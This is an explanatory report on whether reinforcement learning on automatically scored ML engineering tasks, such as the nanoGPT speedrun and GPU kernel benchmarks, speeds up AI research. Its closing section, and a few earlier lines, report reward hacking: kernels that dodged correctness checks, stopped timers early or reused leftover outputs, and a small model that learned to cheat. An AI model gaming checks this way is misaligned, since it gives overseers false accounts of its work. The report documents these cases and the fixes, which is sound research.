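# Machine learning engineering tasks with automatic checks, and whether training on them speeds up AI research

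## The claim and the concepts it rests on

Machine learning engineering is the work of building, training and tuning models until they reach a stated score. Engineers do much of this work in short cycles. They change the code, run it, and use the resulting score to decide whether to keep the change. AI systems now carry out such cycles on their own. Because a program can read the score, developers can also use it to train those systems. The claim at issue is that training on automatically scored engineering tasks makes AI systems better at AI research, and that it helps AI research more than most other fields.

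In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) published a project that shows the cycle in its simplest form. He gives an agent (a language model that uses tools to act in steps, such as editing files and running programs) a working script that trains a small language model on a single graphics processor. The agent edits the script, trains for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the edit, then repeats the process. That allows at most twelve experiments an hour, or a little under a hundred in a night. The user no longer edits the training code and writes only the agent's plain-text instructions.

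This loop may improve the script overnight, but it doesn't change the weights of the model that edits the script. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) adds that step to a similar loop. A small language model proposed a changed training script, a computer ran it and returned a performance score, and an algorithm used the score to adjust the model's weights. The claim is about better models, which might help with the next problem too, whereas a better script solves only one.

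### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The general method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a task and makes several complete attempts at it, called rollouts. For an agent, a rollout runs from the first action to the final score. A program called the check or verifier scores each rollout, often with 1 for success and 0 for failure. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats with other tasks. In most versions, a penalty also keeps the model close to where it started. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) write in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the penalty is meant to protect the model's fluency and discourage reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

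A raw score is hard to learn from, because a 1 on an easy task means little and a 1 on a hard task means a lot. The algorithm needs a baseline. PPO, the older method that Tian and Yang used, gets one by training a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced an alternative in its DeepSeekMath work of 2024: group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It drops the critic, which according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is typically as large as the model in training, and compares each rollout with the other rollouts on the same task. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of rollout i is

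$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, within limits that stop any single update from going too far. Here are four groups of four rollouts each:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
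|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, each success is 0.5 above the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.5, gives +1. A lone success in a group of four gets a larger value, +1.73, because the standard deviation shrinks as the rewards in a group become more alike. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same effect for questions a model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

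When every attempt fails, each reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for all of them. The standard deviation is also zero, which would make the formula divide zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by setting a minimum value for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on variants of the algorithm, explains. The result is then zero for every attempt, so the model learns nothing about the task from four full attempts. The same happens when every attempt succeeds, though less is wasted because the model could already do the task.

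Clay and colleagues observed this in a deliberately simple experiment. They rewarded models only for producing one particular line from a film. Qwen2-7B, which produced the line in about 3.5% of its attempts before training, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. When they replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that gave credit for coming close, training could teach behaviour that the starting model almost never showed. The mechanism is the one in the table's third row, but quoting a film is very different from doing a research task, and the 0.5% is not a general threshold.

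Machine learning tasks can give partial credit, which lets a model learn from failed attempts. Suppose that four training scripts aim for a loss of 3.28 and end at 3.30, 3.32, 3.34 and 3.36. A pass-or-fail check gives all four a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. If the reward is instead the loss with its sign reversed, the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the model can learn from the differences. However, dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of those differences. If the four losses were spread a hundred times more narrowly, only because of random variation between runs, the advantages would be nearly the same and the algorithm would reward luck.

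### Three outcomes that a program can measure

Three kinds of result in AI research suit such scoring. One is running time. An engineer who rewrites a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation (such as a matrix multiplication) on a graphics processor, can time it before and after. Another is loss, the model's average prediction error, where lower is better. Researchers usually look at validation loss, the loss on data the model did not train on. The third is the number of tests passed, the usual measure of whether software works correctly. These measures work best in combination, because a kernel can run extremely fast while returning wrong answers.

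The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that appears throughout the literature on automated AI research. Entrants look for the fastest way to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on the validation part of FineWeb, a collection of web text, with eight Nvidia H100 processors. The contest is hosted in Keller Jordan's repository *Modded-NanoGPT*, and its target is the loss that Karpathy's replication of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reached in 45 minutes. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes loss as mainly a requirement that an entry has to meet, and training time as what entrants compete on.

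A contest like this needs prohibitions, because otherwise the easiest way to lower the loss would be to make the validation test easier. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which has agents reproduce past improvements from the speedrun, forbids them to change the training files, the validation files, the amount of validation text or the format of the log.

Entrants have greatly reduced the time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the record at about 3 minutes in January 2025 and at 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. *Aster* (2026) reports that the AI system of that name lowered it from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. In June 2026 a social media post by Wang (2026) credited another automated effort with 77.34 seconds, down from 79.7, though a post is weak evidence for an exact figure. Some of the methods have also been useful outside the contest. Muon, an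 optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights based on its errors), came out of the speedrun, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI later used it to train Kimi K2, a far larger model.

A new best time can come from useful engineering or from a discovery about how language models learn, and the time alone does not show which. Aster gained its 1.6 seconds through engineering, by refining kernels to improve memory loading and reduce repeated computation. *Progress over Points* therefore seems too generous in holding that a new best time "strongly implies" the discovery of innovations in language modelling.

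In a newer track of the same contest, described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), entrants may change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the learning rate and initial weights. The model architecture and the data stay fixed. The winner is the entrant who reaches the target loss in the fewest training steps, so faster code gives no advantage. Results must also clear a statistical noise floor, which keeps entrants from rerunning the same script until they get a lucky random seed.

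### Which parts of AI research end in a number

The speedrun's question, data and measure of success are all set in advance, which is not true of most research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) attempts to list what AI researchers do, which helps show how much of their work resembles the speedrun. (O*NET is the database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks.) It sorts over sixty tasks at frontier AI companies into six categories that follow the research cycle, and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. OpenAI has since applied the scheme to its own coding agents, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the phases much as the table does. The table's last column applies the three outcomes above to each phase and is not from Epoch AI.

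| Phase | Typical work | Does it end in a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | choosing research directions | No |
| Design | planning approaches and experiments | Not until someone runs the experiment |
| Build | writing code, assembling datasets | Code mostly does: tests passed, running time |
| Run | executing and monitoring training runs, keeping clusters healthy | Mostly: loss, speed, hours without failure |
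| Analyze | working out what the results mean | Partly: a program can recompute a statistic, but not settle an explanation |
| Communicate | reporting findings to others | No |

So two of the six phases fit the training method well, and a third fits in part. This count doesn't measure their share of the work, because phases differ in size and a dataset, for example, can usually be judged only by training a model on it. Agents also aren't necessarily already good at work that ends in a number. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimates of agents' success as 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

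Epoch AI drew up its list of human research tasks partly because it worried about what it calls streetlighting, which means extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure. It contrasts fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, "without a clear criterion for success or failure". It also concedes that such a list may mislead if AI systems make progress in ways very different from human research, or if they can skip some of the steps. For example, agents that share information directly may not need the memo a human researcher would write.

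Dean Ball gives the optimistic reading in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He describes the substance of AI research as work like finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing experiments for model training, and building the interfaces through which people use models. A great deal of this, he writes, is "essentially reducible to the engineering of software". He also argues that models are reaching high levels of human competence and that AI companies mean what they say about automating research. He therefore thinks it reasonable to conclude that some form of automated AI research will happen soon.

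Ball asks his readers to grant these premises and does not argue for them at length. The premise about software is most convincing for the first and last items on his list, which fall mainly under building. It is less convincing for designing experiments. The code for an experiment is software, but choosing what to vary and which result would change anyone's mind takes research judgement, the ability to pick the questions, methods and results that deserve further work. Ball's best support is that progress in the field seems to come from many modest gains. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that individual companies make their models roughly four times as efficient each year, and traces this to many separate improvements. The speedrun shows the same pattern on a small scale. But a modest gain can still begin with an idea that nobody would get from a test suite.

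### Five links in the claim

Five conditions must hold for training on scored tasks to speed up AI research more than it speeds up other work.

1. *The tasks can be trained on.* The check has to be accurate, hard to cheat and cheap enough to run very many times, and the model has to succeed now and then. Cost is an obvious place for this to fail. Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 hours of processor time on about 10,000 runs in the fewest-steps track, or some 1.4 hours per run, for a model of only 124 million parameters. Checking the answer to a mathematics problem takes a moment. Tian and Yang built their method around this difficulty: it subtracts from each script's reward a charge for the time the script took to run.

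2. *Training on them works.* The model has to improve on tasks of the same sort that it did not train on, and by doing the work better rather than by gaming the check. There is a live dispute over whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Clay and colleagues' results suggest that the answer turns on the reward, with all-or-nothing scores confined to what the model can already sometimes do.

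3. *Skill transfers from ordinary coding.* Transfer means improvement on a kind of task that the training did not contain. Developers have far more bug fixes and feature requests with test suites than they have research tasks with scores, so a good deal depends on whether practice on the former helps with the latter. It need not. Prime Intellect's agents could write a new optimiser into the code, yet did not always retune the learning rate before judging it, and so dropped promising directions too early. A test suite would not catch that mistake. The claim could survive without this link if direct training on research tasks were effective and cheap enough.

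4. *The trained skills cover much of research.* Here Ball's premise does its work. In the same experiment Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990, and Prime Intellect judged the agents very good at sweeping through settings and stacking known methods together. When the team required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents also needed fresh human records to build on. If research as a whole is like that, training could make the measurable part very fast and leave people to supply the ideas, at whatever speed they can.

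5. *AI research gains more than other fields.* This one is a comparison, and it can be false even if everything before it is true. Mathematicians can have a computer verify a formal proof, and a security researcher can see whether an attack gets in. Both checks may be cheaper than a training run. For AI research to come out ahead, it would need more scorable work than those fields, or better feedback from it, or a larger payoff from each gain, perhaps because better AI research yields better models, which then do more of the research.

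## Theory: what makes a research task trainable by its outcome

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Sometimes the difference runs the other way. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet does people good. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He breaks ease of checking down into five conditions:

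1. Success is objective: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes no more than a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The check has little noise, so the score closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The score is graded, so it ranks solutions to a problem instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei argues that when these conditions hold, the algorithm can make many updates to a model's weights, and each update carries a lot of information. The fifth condition lets a model learn from a group of failed attempts. Wei suggests that a pass-or-fail benchmark can also meet this condition if one averages its results over many problems. The average tracks a model's progress smoothly, but it doesn't help with a problem on which every attempt fails, because it doesn't show which failure came closest.

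His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, by his own account, a hard-to-check benchmark would have struggled to become popular. The law is also hard to refute as stated, because when AI fails at an easily checked task, the task might simply be unsolvable. The law is more useful as a ranking of tasks, because evidence can contradict a ranking.

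Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. An answer key does this for a mathematics competition, good test cases do it for a programming problem, and the rules of the nanoGPT speedrun do it for language-model training. Whether a task meets the conditions therefore depends on how someone has set it up, and a field may gain trainable tasks over time.

Karpathy made a similar argument in November 2025, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Karpathy argued that people can now specify an objective and let an algorithm search for a neural network that meets it, which produces programs that nobody could write by hand. He said the best predictor of where this will work is whether an AI can "practice" the task. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts;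 and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Wei's list does not include resetting, which matters in AI research because researchers can restore a training script in a second but cannot recover the budget used by a large training run.

Karpathy later applied the idea to research. In *The Karpathy Loop*, Kahn (2026) quotes him as saying that a swarm of agents can work on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient proxy "such as training a smaller network". The proxy matters a great deal because testing every idea on a full-size model would take too much compute.

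### Five research tasks against the conditions

The table applies Wei's conditions to five tasks. The ratings are not his.

| Task | Objective | Quick | In bulk | Low noise | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | Yes, if the output must also be correct | Yes | Yes | Mostly; timings vary a little | Yes |
| Fix a failing test suite | Yes, as far as the tests go | Usually | Yes | Mostly | Partly, by share of tests passed |
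| Lower the loss of a small model | Yes | Minutes to hours | Only with many processors | Not for small gains | Yes |
| Find a change that helps at large scale | Yes, in principle | No | No | No, if a small model stands in for the large one | Yes |
| Choose a research question | No | No | No | No | No |

Kernel and test-suite tasks come close to meeting all five conditions. Checking whether a change lowers a small model's loss takes longer than Wei's "few seconds", since even Karpathy's very short experiments take five minutes each. A slow check makes training more expensive but doesn't rule it out, and Tian and Yang trained a model on rewards from such checks.

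The condition about noise covers two problems. The first is that a script can give a slightly different loss each time it runs, which researchers can reduce by averaging more runs. The second is that a score can measure something slightly different from what researchers want, and averaging doesn't correct this mismatch. Random variation is the main difficulty in measuring small models, but the mismatch matters most when researchers use small models to predict large ones.

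### What it costs to measure a small difference

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) is a later study of 18 AI models on the fewest-steps track of the speedrun. The target is 3.28, but the study accepts a record only if eight runs of the new script average below 3.27859. With that margin of 0.00141, a script whose true average is exactly 3.28 passes by luck about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect did not publish the rest of the calculation, which is arithmetic from those two numbers.

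In a normal distribution, a result this lucky lies 3.09 standard errors from the mean. The standard error of an eight-run average is the run-to-run standard deviation, σ, divided by the square root of eight. Therefore

$$3.09 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{8}} = 0.00141, \qquad \sigma \approx 0.0013$$

Measurements from the timed version of the speedrun agree with this. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, Yale student djdumpling (2026) reports standard deviations between about 0.0009 and 0.0015 for several versions of the script.

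Comparing two scripts takes more runs than comparing one script with a fixed target, because both averages are uncertain. Suppose that the true difference in loss is δ and that each script runs n times. At the same strictness, the comparison detects the difference half the time (a power of 50%) when

$$n = 2\left(\frac{3.09\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs. The last column below uses 1.4 processor-hours per run, from Prime Intellect's earlier experiment. This figure is probably low because the agents in that experiment stopped some runs early.

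| True difference in loss | Runs of each script | Runs in total | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 8 | 16 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 32 | 64 | 90 |
| 0.0005 | 127 | 254 | 356 |

Detecting a real difference four times out of five, instead of half the time, would take about 13 runs of each script if the difference were 0.002 and about 206 if it were 0.0005. Training multiplies the compute needed. If a GRPO group contained eight scripts and each needed 127 runs, scoring the group would take about 1,400 processor-hours.

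Reinforcement learning doesn't need this much certainty about every attempt, since errors partly cancel over thousands of attempts, but noise still slows learning. Suppose the true losses of the scripts in a group have a standard deviation of 0.002, and each script runs once. About 70% of the variance in their scores then reflects real differences. If the standard deviation is only 0.0005, that share falls to about 13%, and the rest is luck. GRPO still gives the second group advantages as large as the first group's.

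Many attempts also make lucky passes likely. If agents submitted a thousand scripts no better than the target, the chance that at least one would pass Prime Intellect's test would be about 63%. Prime Intellect fixes the random seeds, but an agent can still submit many different scripts.

Even careful people misjudge differences of this size. The record that djdumpling describes came from a change to the model's attention mechanism that allowed 30 fewer training steps. The post reports that the new script's loss was 0.00076 lower than the old one's, with a p-value of about 0.0014. But based on the post's own averages and standard deviations, from ten runs of each script, that difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, which chance would produce roughly one time in ten. The reported p-value fits a different test, which checks whether the new script's average loss is below 3.28. A better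 comparison runs both scripts for the shorter schedule, and it shows that the change does help, with a gap of about 0.0045, or ten standard errors.

Researchers can therefore save many runs by choosing a comparison in which the effect is large. They can also give both scripts the same random seed. Some of the models in Prime Intellect's study found that the loss varies much less between runs with the same seed, which let them detect smaller differences without more runs. A third option is to ignore small gains. The rules of another contest, given in *record submissions*, require a new record to beat the previous one by at least 0.005 nats (the unit of these losses). This means fewer runs are needed to check a record, but if AI progress consists largely of modest improvements, as Ball's argument suggests, a strict minimum would discard many of them.

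### Discoveries that take decades to check

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes the idea that AI will be especially good at scientific breakthroughs because science is verifiable. If the Earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift over the year. Ancient critics rejected Aristarchus's sun-centred system because they saw no such shift, and nobody measured it until 1838. Copernicus's 1543 model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, which had accumulated many corrections, and it wasn't simpler either. A reward for accurate prediction would have favoured Ptolemy's model. The advantage of Copernicus's theory was that the planets' apparent backward motion followed naturally from it, whereas Ptolemy had to add that motion specially.

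Patel also compares two cases in which the same reasoning led to opposite results. Uranus strayed from its predicted path, so Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he predicted. Mercury strayed too, so astronomers looked for a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Patel concludes that it is almost impossible to know in advance which research programme will be fruitful, and that nobody can easily build a reinforcement learning loop for big conceptual breakthroughs. He thinks a society of AI scientists would need some members that stubbornly pursue unpopular ideas for decades.

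Many questions in AI research can be settled faster than this. A short run can show whether a script lowers the loss, and engineers often want a method that works even if no one can explain it. Patel's point applies better when a new approach competes with one that people have tuned for a long time. djdumpling observes that in the speedrun, a replacement for any part of the script has to beat a version that experts tuned by hand for months, while an addition only has to improve the script. Ptolemy's model had a similar advantage over Copernicus's. An agent rewarded after each attempt has little reason to stay with a replacement that starts out worse.

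A short experiment can also reject a method that needs longer to work. The Yale group tried several optimisers that build up slow-moving averages during training, and none helped. According to djdumpling, this is because the averages need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, longer than the whole run. The optimisers might do well in longer training, but the group didn't test this.

### From small models to large ones

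Verification is also slow in AI research when it means checking whether a result from a small model holds for a large one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an expensive failure of this kind. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than the amount of training data, so early language models were trained on too little data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to methodological choices that mainly distort results in small models.

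Lourie and colleagues think the problem is usually poor tuning, not small size itself. They looked for scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, in models of 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a usable law. With 64, the law was visible but predicted the loss of larger models poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. About 8% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

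This is encouraging about what small experiments can reveal, but it means each answer takes more compute. The team tested its approach on an old question about language models: whether normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a workable range, should go before or after each block of computation. The test took 1,535 training runs. By the team's own figures for relative compute, that equals about 4.6 runs of a billion-parameter model. This is a small amount for settling a question that once took the field nearly three years, but it would be an enormous amount for calculating the reward for a single attempt in training.

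The runs also didn't settle the question on their own, because the answer for very large models depended on an assumption about the loss that remains however large a model gets. Placing the layers after each block looked better at large enough sizes if this remaining loss could differ between the two designs, but placing them before stayed ahead if it was assumed to be the same for both. Lourie and colleagues chose "before", partly because that design was easier to tune and partly because it did better at the sizes they had tested. That is a sensible judgement, but a program that returned only the predicted loss could have rewarded either answer. Their largest test model had 268 million parameters, so the runs provide little direct evidence about the largest models. They also limit their method to changes in the model, because it relies on a link between loss and ability that breaks when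 the training data changes.

Work on optimisers gives similar warnings. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that a new optimiser's advantage may shrink when just one setting is slightly wrong, so a score can depend on how carefully someone tuned each optimiser. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review, notes that larger datasets change the relative importance of early and late training, and that spreading a run over many machines changes an optimiser's overhead. It advises researchers who can't run large tests not to overclaim from small ones.

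Some results do carry over, as Muon did from the speedrun to Kimi K2. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the biggest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. If that is right, tricks that only help small models will pass small experiments, while the ideas that would help large models most will look less useful than they are.

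Karpathy's answer is to tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. He had an agent tune a small model for two days, and it made about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that helped. VentureBeat reports that on a larger model, which Kahn describes as still fairly small, these changes together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. Testing ideas on larger models can catch those that stop working as models grow, but it can't recover an idea that was dropped because it failed on the smallest model. If the scores are used as rewards, nearly all of them come from small runs, and the large runs that could correct them are few and come late.

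### What the theory predicts

If Wei and Karpathy are right, training should improve models most at writing kernels and fixing failing test suites, less at lowering the loss of small models, and least at finding changes meant for large models. If models still didn't improve on new kernels after plenty of training, that would be strong evidence against their view. On small-model tasks, progress should be fastest while improvements are large compared with the noise, and should slow as scripts approach the best known result.

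When a score only approximates what researchers want, training should raise the score faster than the quality of the work, because the algorithm rewards anything that raises the score. The gap could come from deliberate cheating or from honest methods that work only on small models.

Wei also expects a "jagged edge", with AI much better at tasks that are easy to check. In AI research, that would mean AI improves quickly at engineering and much more slowly at research judgement. If a model trained only on scored engineering tasks also became much better at choosing research questions, the training would be improving skills that the check doesn't measure, and Patel's objection would be much weaker.

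In theory, there is little reason to expect AI research to gain more than mathematics from training on automatically checked tasks. A computer can check a formal proof without random noise, and the result doesn't change when someone uses a larger model. But a proof usually passes or fails as a whole, so measures such as speed and loss have an advantage on hard problems because they can show partial progress. AI research would gain more only if that advantage, or the value of the improvements themselves, outweighed the greater effort of checking them.

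## Training experiments: faster GPU kernels

If Wei's conditions are right, training should help most with kernel writing. The engineer starts with a program that already works, usually written in PyTorch, the library most AI researchers use to build their models, and tries to write a kernel that returns the same output in less time. The check gives both versions the same random inputs and compares their outputs, so the original program serves as the answer key. It then times the kernel and gives it a graded score, its speedup over the original. If the original takes 10 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 8, the speedup is 10/8, or 1.25×. At that speed, a hundred timings take about a second, plus the time to compile the code.

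*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks of this kind, and most later studies train or test on them. One hundred tasks are single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, another hundred are short sequences of operations, and fifty are whole neural networks. A well-known way to speed up a sequence is to replace separate kernels, each of which writes its result to memory for the next to read, with a single "fused" kernel that can skip most of those reads and writes. The check tries five random inputs per task, and the main score is the share of tasks on which a model's kernel is both correct and faster than PyTorch.

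The first results were poor. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o1 beat plain PyTorch on 10%, 24% and 12% of tasks at the three levels. One likely reason is that the models were trained on little code in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its processors. DeepSeek-V3's score on the second level rose from 4% with one attempt per task to 37% with a hundred. But even with a hundred attempts, it never wrote a correct kernel for any task in a group of 34 convolution tasks, so it would have learned nothing from an all-or-nothing reward on them.

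### Turning a speedup into a reward

The simplest reward is zero for a wrong output and the speedup itself for a correct one. This works badly when one speedup is much larger than the others. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task, of which one is wrong and the other three reach speedups of 0.8×, 1.25× and 20×. The table shows each attempt's advantage, calculated with the GRPO formula, under four rewards.

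| Reward for a correct kernel | Wrong | 0.8× | 1.25× | 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | −0.66 | −0.56 | −0.51 | +1.73 |
| Speedup, capped at 3 | −1.15 | −0.42 | −0.01 | +1.58 |
| Logarithm of (1 + speedup) | −0.96 | −0.45 | −0.26 | +1.67 |
| Steps of 1, 2 and 3 (wrong = −1) | −1.52 | −0.17 | +0.51 | +1.18 |

In the first row, the 20× kernel pulls the group's mean up to 5.5, so training discourages a useful 1.25× kernel almost as strongly as a wrong one. If the 20× came from a timing error or a cheat, the model also learns to repeat it. A cap or a logarithm shrinks the outlier and widens the gap between wrong kernels and slow ones. (Adding 1 before taking the logarithm keeps a slow but correct kernel above zero.)

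The stepped reward comes from *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A correct kernel earns 1, or 2 if it takes over 5% less time than plain PyTorch. It earns 3 if it also beats PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, by the same margin. The example assumes that the 1.25× kernel beats only plain PyTorch. The drawback is that the reward is capped at 3, so once a kernel earns 3, making it ten times faster doesn't increase the reward.

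The choice of reward affects how fast the resulting kernels run. *DRTriton* (2026), a study of kernels in another programming language, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with several rewards. The model wrote kernels faster than PyTorch's on 3.1% of single-operation tasks when rewarded for the raw speedup, and on 18.6% when rewarded for its logarithm. Dai and colleagues found that replacing their stepped reward with the raw speedup cut the average speedup over the compiler from 2.11× to 1.25× but hardly changed the share of correct kernels.

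### Three training studies

CUDA Agent is the latest of three studies that show how this kind of training developed. The other two date from July 2025. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained Kevin-32B, and in *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model also called CUDA-L1.

| | Kevin-32B | CUDA-L1 | CUDA Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | Seed1.6 |
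| Training tasks | 180 | 250 | 6,000 |
| Test tasks | 100 others | The same 250 | 250 others |
| Reward for a correct kernel | 0.3 plus the speedup | Speedup, with large values clipped | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Baseline | Plain PyTorch | Plain PyTorch | torch.compile |
| Speedup before training | 0.53× | 0.34× | 0.69× |
| Speedup after training | 1.10× | 3.12× | 2.11× |

The last two rows can't be used to rank the three systems, because the studies calculate their averages differently. The first two studies count a failed task as zero and take an ordinary mean. CUDA Agent's figure leaves out failed tasks and is a geometric mean, in which a kernel that doubles the speed and one that halves it cancel out.

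Kevin-32B was trained to write a kernel and then revise it in response to test results, for four turns in all. A wrong first draft can lead to a fast kernel later, so each turn's reward is its own score plus the later scores, multiplied by 0.4 for each turn of delay. If three turns score 0, 0.9 and 1.5, the first turn's reward is 0 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.6. Baronio and colleagues also trained a version with only one turn, but its reward stopped rising after about 50 steps, probably because kernels that needed only one small fix still scored zero. That version reached 0.85× in the final test, compared with 1.10× for Kevin-32B.

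These figures take the best of 16 tries at each task, with up to eight turns per try. The average try improved from 0.08× to 0.40×, a larger proportional gain than the best try's. Training therefore made good kernels much more common, as expected if it mostly helps a model use abilities it already has. There is some evidence that it did more. As Baronio and colleagues allowed more tries, Kevin-32B's best result rose faster than the base model's. If training had only made the base model's existing solutions more frequent, the base model should have started to catch up. The starting model still had to be good enough, since a weaker 7-billion-parameter model learned to cheat and made no real progress.

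Li and colleagues trained CUDA-L1 on correct kernels for two rounds before rewarding speed. In the last round, the prompt included earlier kernels with their speedups, so that the model could compare them before writing a new one. However, Li and colleagues trained and tested on the same 250 tasks, and Dai and colleagues object that this makes the results impossible to compare with their own. The main results show that the system can optimise those 250 kernels, but not that the skill extends to new ones. The mean speedup of 3.12× also depends heavily on a few extreme cases. The median is 1.42×, and a single kernel at 120× adds almost 0.5 to the mean.

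The study also shows that timing code reliably can take longer than expected. Li and colleagues found that the same code gave quite different times from one run to the next, so they gave each candidate its own processor and measured it for 30 minutes. That is longer than many small language-model training runs, including Karpathy's five-minute experiments.

CUDA Agent provides the best evidence that training improves kernel writing on new tasks. Dai and colleagues had a language model create problems by combining up to five PyTorch operations, and they removed any that closely resembled a KernelBench task. The model they trained worked as an agent, with tools for editing, testing and timing its code. After training, its kernels beat the compiler on 96.8% of the test tasks, up from 27.2%. (The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures than its results table for two of the three levels.)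 The base model had the same tools, so the tools alone can't explain the improvement. With those tools, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a leading general model at the time, beat the compiler on 66.4% of tasks.

The speedup was smaller on whole neural networks (1.52×) than on short sequences of operations (2.80×). The training and test tasks also share many PyTorch operations, so the result shows that the skill carries over to new combinations of familiar operations, but not that it extends to unfamiliar kinds of kernel. The training also took a lot of engineering. The first run collapsed after 17 steps, and Dai and colleagues had to prepare the model with simpler training and examples of successful work. Testing and timing the kernels used a pool of 128 GPUs.

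### Speedups that disappeared

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used existing language models to search for faster kernels. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. An outside user then found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the test code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Dai and colleagues cite a post reporting that one kernel with a claimed 150× speedup was three times slower than the original. Sakana admitted the fault in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

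CUDA-L1 had a similar problem. The paper's abstract still gives an average speedup of 17.7×, but the results and conclusion give the corrected figure of 3.12×. A graphics processor can work through several queues of instructions at once, and KernelBench timed only the main one. In 82 of the 250 tasks, the model's code moved work to another queue, so the timer stopped before the work had finished. Other kernels delayed the calculation until the correctness check read the output, or made the problem smaller. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that did no work but passed because the check read memory where the original program had left the right answer.

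Researchers have since closed many of these gaps. Li and colleagues made the timer wait for every queue and raised the number of random inputs from 5 to 1,000. Dai and colleagues locked the test files so the agent couldn't change them. *The FM Agent* (2025) cut the permitted numerical error by a factor of 100 and increased the number of timing runs from 10 to 128.

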